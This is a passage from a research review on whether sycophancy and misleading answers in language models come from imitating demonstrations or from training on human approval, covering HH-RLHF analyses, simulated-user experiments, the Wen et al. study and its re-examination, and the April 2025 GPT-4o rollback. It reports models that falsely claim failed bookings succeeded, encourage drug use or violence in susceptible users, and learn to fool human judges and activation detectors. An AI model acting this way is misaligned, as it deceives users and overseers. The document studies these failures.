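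To test whether human ratings might be responsible, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset called HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using these labels predicted the workers' choices correctly 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as a much larger reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response the workers chose, but no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The workers also favored truthful responses, other things being equal.

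This analysis did not separate agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI grader make that distinction in HH-RLHF and two other datasets. The grader matched the majority judgment of three researchers on 92 percent of 299 test items. For each dataset, the team took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

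| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because the user was right. But on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the response they like better, voters strongly favored responses that agreed with users who were wrong about a moral or personal matter. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset built with raters from five countries to study differences in values, slightly preferred disagreement in such cases. The two datasets also contain different conversations, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole gap. Even if agreement is usually deserved in a dataset, a reward model trained on it may learn to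 favor agreement in general.

### Training on simulated users

Preference data only show what raters reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when it trains on such rewards. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. The model held conversations with simulated users, who were also language models, and the users gave its replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, a method called KTO made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. (OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025.)

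In one task, a user wanted to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In another task, users told an AI therapist that they were tempted to take drugs, steal or become violent, and rewarded it for encouraging them, which it began to do within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

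Real people would seldom reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment but made only a small share of the users susceptible. The descriptions of these users implied they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. When these users made up 2 percent of the population, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and advised everyone else properly. The pattern persisted when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

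The majority gives a small minority little protection because the formula for approval optimization applies to each prompt separately. If a prompt contains clues about the user, the formula favors the answer rated best for that user. The minority's rarity affects training only by providing fewer examples to learn from, but it also makes the problem hard to find. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, an inspector who reads 100 random conversations has a 13 percent chance of seeing none from those users.

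Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. On the sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues and a test of toxic language, the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75 percent of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the test scores. Williams and colleagues also had another AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the flight task the model went from lying about bookings to more subtly trying to talk the user out of traveling.

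The targeting looks deliberate, and the researchers examined the model's private reasoning for signs of intent. When the model encouraged a susceptible user, it almost always argued that this was for the user's own good. It was often willing to deceive the user for that purpose, and in rare cases its stated motive was openly harmful. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but they caution that it may not have produced the answer, so it doesn't show whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. The findings are also limited because the users were simulated, and researchers dispute how far results with human judges show the same effect.

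Hu and colleagues ran a related experiment in which two copies of a model learned from the same users in different ways. The model again played a therapist, and simulated users rated the conversations. One copy imitated the 10,000 highest-rated conversations. The other used KTO to learn from those and the 10,000 lowest-rated ones. With only well-meaning users, the deception rate was 27.9 percent. When 10 percent of users had harmful views, it was 30.5 percent for the imitator and 31.1 percent for the KTO model. When all users had harmful views, it was 36.5 percent for the imitator and 32.2 percent for the KTO model.

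The imitator did no better here because it copied conversations selected using the users' ratings. A cleaner comparison would use demonstrations that an overseer wrote without seeing any ratings.

### Truthfulness before and after preference training

Developers often train models on comparisons between answers, using RLHF or direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. If these comparisons cause a model to lie, it should lie more often as this training proceeds.

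Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Machine Bullshit*, using a shopping assistant based on Llama-3-8B. The user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has information that shows the cheapest product has the feature, shows it lacks the feature, or doesn't establish either. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction.

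| Assistant's information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probability it gave to each option in a multiple-choice question. To measure how closely its claims followed these beliefs, they defined an index

BI = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

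An honest model scores near 0, as does a consistent liar, whose claims are the opposite of its beliefs, while a model whose claims are unrelated to its beliefs scores near 1. After RLHF, the assistant made positive claims much more often, even when it gave them a low probability. Liang and colleagues conclude that it still represented the truth internally but had become indifferent to reporting it. A habit of saying yes would produce much the same numbers, so the result is better evidence of indifference than of a plan to mislead.

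Ordinary preference training has a much smaller effect on sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. The table gives the three models' average score on each test.

| Sycophantic behavior | Base model | After imitating example answers | After preference training |
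|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| Flatters or avoids contradicting the user in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, lowered it in four others and left one unchanged. The largest increases in flattering personal advice came while the models imitated example answers. Yang and colleagues also found that the example answers triggered an internal activation pattern associated with sycophancy about as strongly as the preference data did. The models had also seen 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference examples.

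These findings don't rule out human ratings as a cause of sycophancy. Other AI models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had gone through preference training themselves, so a new model can inherit sycophancy that an older one learned from its raters. In all three families, the preferred responses also triggered the sycophancy pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, so the comparisons slightly favored sycophancy. Unlike these models, the shopping assistant was trained only for immediate satisfaction, in a setting where the user couldn't check its claims.

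A model can also become less reliable without becoming sycophantic or deceptive. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their fine-tuned versions roughly 22,000 factual questions. They counted the wrong answers to which a model assigned an average per-token probability of at least 0.95. Fine-tuning increased the number of these answers by a factor of 10 to 35. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 50 to 1,768.

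The chat format caused part of the increase. When the researchers removed it, most of the increase remained for Mistral-7B, and the other two models they checked still made four to six times as many confident errors as their base versions. In one family of Llama models, training to imitate example answers concentrated probability on fewer answers, and preference training then widened the lead of the most probable one. This test does not involve deception, and the model may simply be wrong. But developers can no longer use a low probability to decide which answers to check.

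### Telling the two causes apart

Suppose 8 percent of the adviser's written answers agree with a caller's mistaken belief, and a model that imitates her does the same. The developers then train this model on ratings. If the rater scores agreeing answers 0.5 higher than correcting ones, the share of agreeing answers rises to 19 percent at β = 2 and to 51 percent at β = 5. If the rater scores both kinds equally, the share stays at 8 percent. If the rater scores correcting answers 0.5 higher, it falls below 1 percent at β = 5.

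An investigator who finds the model agreeing with mistaken callers can first search the demonstrations for the same fault. If 8 percent of them contain it and the model shows it half the time, imitation alone is a poor explanation, at least if the model samples its answers. But failing to find the fault doesn't rule out imitation. The models that Hu and colleagues trained on wrong mathematics or medical advice became more likely to lie about unrelated subjects, although no demonstration contained such lies. A safer approach is to test a copy of the model from just before the training on ratings, as Yang and colleagues did.

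The next test is how the fault changes as optimization continues. If it keeps growing while the demonstrations stay the same, the ratings are probably rewarding it. The shopping assistant's false claims and the AI therapist's harmful advice both fit this pattern. Growth alone is weak evidence, since the falsehoods in TruthfulQA also became more common as models got larger, without any ratings. Faults that ratings encourage also don't always grow steadily. When Sharma and colleagues optimized responses against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased, which is consistent with the theorem by Shapira and colleagues.

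The most informative experiment is to change the judge and keep everything else the same. Sharma and colleagues did this by adding a passage to the reward model's input in which the user asks for truthful answers. Best-of-N sampling with this version chose more truthful responses than sampling with the original. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed the judge during training. They had an AI judge reward Llama 3.2 3B according to instructions that either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the models whose judge emphasized these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. This difference is small, given that the researchers had picked values likely to favor sycophancy. When the values were chosen at random, emphasizing them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

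Changing only the user who talks to the finished model is much less informative. People adapt what they say to their listeners, and a model that predicts human text can learn to do the same. Before any training on ratings, Yang and colleagues' base models sided with the user's stated opinion about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a neutral model. In tests of 14 finished models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that describing the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points, without further training.

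Sycophancy in current models probably comes from both imitation and approval optimization. Models learn much of it from text and example answers, and ratings can increase or reduce it depending on the judge.

### When evaluators can check the facts

Ratings can also remove falsehoods that imitation would preserve, such as a myth that all the demonstrators believe. An evaluator who looks up the facts can give the myth a low rating, and training then makes the model repeat it less often than the demonstrators do. This is probably one reason chat models do better on TruthfulQA than base models of similar ability, although imitation of carefully written answers may also have contributed.

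The evaluator does have to check for made-up facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA to 0.472. The paper's own method labels each response by whether it contains made-up facts and uses these labels when comparing responses. The table compares the two methods by the share of answers with made-up facts. In these runs, the new method also left out every pair in which both responses contained such facts.

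| Model | Standard DPO | DPO with factuality labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.0% | 17.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 6.2% |

The labels reduced errors in every model, even though the new method trained on 35,000 comparisons instead of 45,000. An AI judge measured the results, so any errors it shares with the source of the labels would not show up in the table. Labels like these are also easiest to produce for claims that someone can look up. The helpline could label claims about tax thresholds by checking the current handbook, but the evaluator can't use a handbook to check whether a caller's flight was booked.

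## Studies that compare human approval with actual quality

Experiments with planted errors use programs or AI models as evaluators, so they don't show whether training teaches a model to fool people. To find that out, researchers need tasks with trusted answers. People who haven't seen those answers judge the model's work from before and after training, and the researchers compare their verdicts with the trusted answers.

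### Measuring the gap

Suppose the helpline has reviewers mark the model's answers to 100 questions as right or wrong, both before and after it trains the model on the adviser's ratings. A tax lawyer with unlimited time supplies the trusted answers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right and approved | 35 | 37 |
| Right but rejected | 15 | 13 |
| Wrong but approved | 20 | 33 |
| Wrong and rejected | 30 | 17 |
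| **Approval rate** | 55% | 70% |
| **Correctness** | 50% | 50% |
| **Evaluation error** | 35% | 46% |
| **False positive rate** | 40% | 66% |

The approval rate is the share of all answers that reviewers mark as right, and correctness is the share that are right. Evaluation error is the share of verdicts that are mistaken, whether reviewers approve a wrong answer or reject a right one. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that reviewers approve. In this example, approval rises by 15 points even though the model is no more accurate than before.

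Let F be the share of all answers that are wrong but approved, and M the share that are right but rejected. Then

approval rate − correctness = F − M
evaluation error = F + M.

The first line is the approval gap, which grows from 5 to 20 points. The gap can be zero even when reviewers judge poorly. If they approve 20 wrong answers and reject 20 right ones, the gap is zero but 40 of their verdicts are mistaken.

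The false positive rate can be misleading too. As with fixed checkers, it can rise while the number of undetected errors falls, because the remaining mistakes are the hard ones. One precaution is to calculate the rate only on questions the model gets wrong both times.

### Reading passages and writing programs

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) took these measurements with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. In their reading task, the model gets a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picks one of two answers and argues for it. The answers treated as correct were chosen by readers who had no time limit. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes every test for that problem. Problems have 34 tests on average.

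Before approval optimization, both models had learned by imitation, Llama-2-7B from 531 example answers with arguments and Deepseek-Coder-7B from about 2,100 problems with reference programs. The study therefore compares each imitator with the same model after approval optimization, although different people supplied the demonstrations and the ratings.

For the reading task, the researchers trained two reward models for separate runs. A general one learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, and a task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so in the programming task a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. This was meant to resemble how people check programs. Participants in a pilot study had used an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation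 with people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

The judges were 35 people hired online, who had three minutes for each reading answer, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. They judged both models on 250 questions per task without knowing which model wrote what, and nobody judged the same question twice. They earned more for correct verdicts. Each judge gave a confidence level, and only levels above 50 percent counted as approval.

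| Reward in training | Change in approval | Evaluation error | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three runs, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. The two equations above show that practically all of the extra approval in that run went to wrong answers. Approval rose by 9.4 points, so the gap between approval and correctness grew by 9.4 + 1.8 = 11.2 points, while evaluation error grew by 7.4. The share of answers that were wrong but approved must therefore have risen by 9.3 points, and the share that were right but rejected must have fallen by 1.9.

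With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time. Approval rose by only 6 points, so they must also have rejected more correct answers than before.

Wen and colleagues calculated false positive rates only on questions that both models got wrong, roughly 100 per task. Depending on the run, between 71 and 90 percent of the judges made more errors on the trained model, so a few gullible judges can't explain the results. The judges also kept trying. They used the full three minutes on both models' reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

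The judges' comments suggest what changed. Before the training, a wrong argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterward, arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence, such as statistics about the economics of publishing, looked more relevant. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied more on running tests. Wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote. One such program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, while the starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but failed the judge's first test.

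As a control, the researchers repeated the training with rewards based on the trusted answers. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, since the training method was the same. The researchers also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activations. A similar detector had identified deliberately planted bad behavior almost perfectly, but theirs did little better than chance on the model trained for approval.

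### The re-examination

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the experiment may have caused much of this effect. They had planned to build on the study and became suspicious while rerunning its code. They don't doubt the general risk. Carroll had helped run the experiments in which an AI therapist learned to exploit simulated users, and Fluri had worked on the theory of errors in reward models.

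Their main finding was that the reward model in the reading task received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story. It therefore could not determine which answer was right, and could at best reward arguments that sounded right.

The model in training also had limited access to each story, because the code cut it to its first 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6 percent of the shortened stories in the training set, and 86.4 percent of those in the validation set, no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The models they trained with this code each picked a single letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. If the model can't find the right answer and the evaluator can't recognize it, training can improve little except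 how convincing the model's arguments are.

They first reproduced the failure without human judges. The reward rose while accuracy fell from about 52 percent to about 50. Then they gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which meant switching from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, a model that could read longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time accuracy rose with the reward, from 49 to 72 percent.

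In a further run, they kept the new model and the new instructions but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so by their definition the failure had disappeared before they repaired either of the faults they considered most serious. The original result is evidently fragile, but the missing stories can't be the whole reason for it. Their definition is also narrower than the approval gap because it requires accuracy to fall, while the gap widens even if a model's ratings rise and its accuracy stays at 50 percent.

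Chandna and colleagues had a tight budget, and each training run took eight high-end processors about three days. They retested only one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model, and did not rerun the human study. So nobody knows how often people would approve the repaired model's wrong answers, which are still 28 percent of the total.

For the programming task, they only inspected the code and data. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have taught the model to write dense programs that are hard for people to follow. Still, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

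The original researchers replied that they had built the flaws in on purpose. People with little time can't check a long article, so they used a reward model without the article to represent a hurried human evaluator. They added that common training software cuts off long texts and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else. The researchers had never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and they stood by the word "unintended", while granting that intention is a matter of degree. Their critics answered that the paper mentions none of these choices. The earlier experiments it was modeled on had also given judges some help, such as a tool that confirmed whether a quotation appeared in the story.

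The reply is right that hurried evaluators are common. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, and the study's judges had three. But they had the passage in front of them and could at least search it for a quotation. The reward model didn't have the passage, so it was a weaker evaluator than the hurried people it represented.

The human measurements are still valid, and nobody has disputed that people approved more of these models' wrong answers after the training. The programming result is stronger than the other two because its reward did depend on whether the program worked, though it rests on ten judges and only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). The study can no longer support the claim that a standard training pipeline has this effect, or any estimate of how large the effect would normally be. The reading task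 is better understood as a test of an evaluator who can't check the facts, and its result agrees with the theory of evaluators who see only part of the work. An adviser who rates drafts without opening the caller's file would be in much the same position.

### Copying a confident style

People can also overrate models trained by imitation. After ChatGPT appeared, many developers trained small open models on its answers and claimed that these models nearly matched it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations users had posted online.

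About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the imitators did worse than the models they started from.

| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
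| None (starting model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations with ChatGPT | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. The imitators had learned its style. The share of their answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 percent to 98 or 99 percent. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitator trained on the most data also used one 81 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the starting model. One imitator, when asked to compare two learning algorithms, wrote a tidy overview and a list of differences as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong.

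This is consistent with the theory of imitation. A small model can't match a demonstrator that knows far more, so it copies what it can, and style is easier to copy than knowledge. When it lacks the facts, it learns to state something anyway. The last row of the table shows that demonstrations could still improve the model's score. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the larger model on about 6,000 examples of the kind of question in the test, it gained 7 of the 11 points that had separated it from ChatGPT.

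The crowdworkers and the factual test dealt with different questions, so this comparison doesn't quite measure the approval gap, and nobody can calculate a false positive rate from it. The demonstrator, ChatGPT, was also unusual because OpenAI had trained it on human ratings. Its confident style may therefore have come from approval optimization before the imitators copied it. A tax adviser who writes plainly and admits when she is unsure would pass on a different style.

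Unlike in the runs by Wen and colleagues, the crowdworkers' ratings soon leveled off as the researchers added more imitation data. An imitator can become as convincing as its demonstrator, but its training doesn't reward it for becoming more convincing than that.

Later studies have found the same loss of accuracy, though without human judges. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that when a small Qwen model was trained on 15,000 examples from a public set of instructions and answers, its accuracy on factual questions outside the training set fell 7.4 points from its peak. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) compares a model trained on fluent, unchecked synthetic answers with its starting model on 50 prompts. An AI judge rated the starting model more accurate on 16 prompts, the trained model more accurate on 2, and the two equal on the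 rest. On four prompts, outside sources confirmed that the trained model had confidently stated something false where the starting model had not. The starting model declined to answer only twice, so refusals don't explain its advantage.

The mismatch between the demonstrations and the model's knowledge seems to matter. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), nearly every method that fitted the demonstrations to what the model already knew raised the share of the model's claims that evidence supported. The stricter methods did so partly by making the model say less.

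### Explanations that don't expose errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) follows the same models through imitation and then preference training, making it the closest thing so far to a direct comparison of the two. The study tested whether a model's explanation helps a reader tell if its answer is right. It used Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, two open models whose developers had released copies from each stage, and covered mathematics and general knowledge. Three AI models rated each answer, first alone and then with its explanation.

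The table shows what happened with Tulu's wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The third column covers errors that the raters had missed when they saw only the answer, and the fourth covers errors they had caught.

| Stage | Accuracy | Missed errors that raters caught with the explanation | Caught errors that raters still caught with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32% | 70% | 90% |
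| After imitating example answers | 66% | 72% | 87% |
| After preference training | 82% | 60% | 82% |
| Final model | 88% | 66% | 83% |

After preference training, the explanations helped raters find fewer hidden errors and led them to abandon more correct verdicts. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training makes all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers. Their full results cover two models and four sets of questions. In all eight cases, raters kept fewer of their correct rejections after preference training than before it, by about 4 points on average. The imitation stage had no consistent effect, lowering the number kept in four cases and raising it in the other four.

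A drop of 4 points is small next to the rise in false positives that Wen and colleagues reported, and some of it may come from the harder mix of errors that remains. Since accuracy rose from 66 to 82 percent, the total number of undetected errors could easily have fallen. The setup may also have made explanations look more misleading than they are, because raters could reason at length when they saw only the answer but had to respond immediately when they saw the explanation. This can't explain the difference between the stages, though, since the same rule applied at every stage.

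To check their AI raters against people, Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition mathematics problems. The students were correct 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the explanation, so the explanations had at best no effect. The AI raters agreed with the students moderately well. But the student experiment was too small to compare the training stages, so the finding about preference training depends entirely on the AI raters.

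Much larger collections of human verdicts exist, but they usually lack trusted answers. Search Arena, a site where people compare AI systems that search the web, has gathered more than 12,000 votes. For *Search Arena* (2025), three experts reviewed 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, they agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The researchers did not call the preferred answer the correct one. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) also avoids equating the two in its study of how formatting, length and language correlate with winning across about 137,000 French votes. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that fluency and citations strongly influence human evaluators and can hide factual mistakes. These studies make it plausible that ratings reward presentation, but they can't show how much accuracy a model loses by training on those ratings.

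After RLHF, more than 80 percent of responses from the shopping assistant studied by Liang and colleagues received the highest possible rating. The assistant also made more unverified claims, used more vague wording and more often misled the customer with true but selective statements.

### What a decisive comparison would need

None of these studies had the same people demonstrate a task and rate answers to it. In a decisive experiment, advisers would spend half their hours writing answers and the other half rating drafts, on tax questions whose answers specialists had already agreed on. The researchers would train one copy of a model on the written answers and another on the ratings. They would test the first copy both when it samples its answers and when it gives the most likely one, and save the second at several points during training. A third copy, trained on the specialists' answers,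 would show how much the model could have learned, as in the control by Wen and colleagues.

The re-examination adds the requirement that researchers confirm, before training, that the model has enough information to find the right answer and that the evaluator has enough to recognize it. They could then withhold the caller's file from the evaluator in a separate run and measure the effect, instead of discovering the omission in the code a year later.

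The advisers and people who took no part in the training should all judge every finished model, in the same weeks and in random order. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) draws on Chatbot Arena, where people have judged unchanged models for many months, and argues that the judges' standards have risen. If the judges saw the imitator in spring and the other model in autumn, higher standards could hide an increase in persuasiveness. Some judges should have no time limit, to show whether the errors are hard to find even with plenty of time.

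The experiment's statistical power depends more on the number of wrong answers than on the number of questions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 40 to 50 percent, at the usual level of significance, the researchers would need nearly 400 wrong answers from each model. The roughly 100 that Wen and colleagues had were enough to detect a rise of 24 points but not one of 10. The calculation also assumes that verdicts are independent. Verdicts by the same judge are not, so the experiment would also need many judges, and it should report how often they agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most major papers on RLHF do not report agreement.

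The trusted answers and the scoring rules need checking too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored one set of model outputs with different AI judges and cutoffs, and the share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also found that 18 percent of the scenarios in DeceptionBench, which Hu and colleagues used to measure dishonesty, lacked the facts needed to grade an answer. Researchers can guard against choosing convenient rules by fixing them in advance. For *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the author signed the definitions before anyone could calculate how many approved programs were wrong. A second AI system also recomputed several of the main figures from the raw data alone.

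Results from several training runs of each kind could distinguish the two routes. If the gap opens while the model learns from the advisers' written answers and then stays the same with further imitation, the model has picked up a style that its knowledge doesn't support. As in the tests for sycophancy, a gap that keeps growing with more optimization suggests that the ratings are the cause, provided the gap doesn't also grow in the copy trained on trusted answers.

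## What deployed systems show

Companies usually release a model without a matching copy that went through only one of the two kinds of training. User reports can show that a fault exists, roughly how common it is in the situations users encounter, and when it first appeared. If the company withdraws an update and the fault disappears, the update as a whole was probably responsible. Finding out which part of the training caused the fault would require training the model again without that part, and companies rarely publish such comparisons.

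Released systems can show something that experiments with planted errors can't, which is who notices a fault that nobody was looking for.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company normally trained a text-predicting model to imitate ideal answers written by people or existing models, then applied reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals included correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer, and their relative weights shaped the final model.

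The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

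A calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can do this together. Suppose a flattering answer earns 0.2 less total reward than a frank one, and each of three changes raises the reward for flattery by 0.1. The starting model flatters 10 percent of the time, and the optimization pressure β is 10. Under the old rewards, training lowers flattery to 1.5 percent. With any one of the changes, training lowers it to 4 percent, which a tester could easily overlook. With all three, flattery earns more than frankness, and training raises it to 23 percent.

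The thumbs ratings also came from the same people who had written the prompts. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, who thinks sycophancy probably results from having one person do both. Shapira and colleagues later made a similar conjecture in their theory of how training amplifies sycophancy. Lambert, a researcher who writes about training methods, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings and that this model was too easy to over-optimize. OpenAI's account doesn't give enough detail to check this.

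Several groups and tests had judged the update before its release, and most of them missed the fault.

| Evaluator | What it judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Set tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Did not stop the release |
| A/B tests | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small share of users | Users seemed to like it |
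| Expert testers | Their own conversations with the model | Some felt it was slightly off |
| OpenAI after the release | Early use, internal signals and user feedback | Fault clear within two days |

The A/B test was misleading even though it had a control group of users who kept the old model. Users' thumbs ratings were part of both the test and the new reward, so training had made the model better at earning good ratings. The test would probably have shown higher approval whether or not the answers had improved. Adding more users would not have solved this, because the test was a second evaluator that shared the first one's errors.

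The expert testers noticed something wrong but could not say exactly what. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh favorable numbers against a few people's unease, and it based its decision on the numbers.

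OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. The fault was clear by Sunday. Late that night, the company tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Lambert estimates that the episode lasted about three and a half days and describes a huge backlash from users.

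User feedback helped cause the problem and later helped expose it. One likely reason is that a thumbs-up records how a person feels about a single answer right after reading it, while someone who complains publicly may have had time to think or may have seen the same flattery in other people's conversations.

Afterward, OpenAI decided that problems with hallucination, deception or personality could block a release even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes were meant to detect problems, while the fix for the model itself was to return to the previous version.

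The rollback is good evidence that the update caused the fault, since little else about the product or its users changed from one week to the next. It can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed, because OpenAI released and reversed all the changes together. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Maia and the moves of ordinary chess players

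Maia is a family of chess programs that predict the move a human would play. It learns from people's games and gets no reward for winning or for pleasing anyone, so its mistakes can't come from seeking approval. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced the first version, a set of nine models. Each was trained on 12 million Lichess games between players rated within the same 100-point range, and the ranges ran from 1100 to 1900.

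The model trained on the weakest players correctly predicted at most 50.8 percent of moves, and the one trained on the strongest at most 52.9 percent. A player typically has more than 30 moves to choose from. Each model was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on, usually one rating range higher, and less accurate the further a player's rating was from that level. Perfect prediction is impossible because two people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position.

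Unlike most released systems, Maia can be compared with programs that play badly for other reasons. Developers weaken the engine Stockfish by limiting how many moves ahead it looks. These versions predicted only 33 to 41 percent of human moves, and all of them predicted strong players better than weak ones. Early training versions of another engine, Leela, didn't match players of a particular level either. A weak program therefore doesn't automatically make the mistakes of a weak human, and Maia's resemblance to people of a given level comes from training on their games.

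Maia reproduces good moves more reliably than bad ones. Its accuracy fell as the quality of the human's move fell, but the Maia models almost always predicted even blunders better than any version of Leela did. This fits the theory that imitation copies common mistakes more easily than scattered ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, and it clearly beat simpler methods. With a similar network for the tax adviser, a supervisor would know which of her answers to check first.

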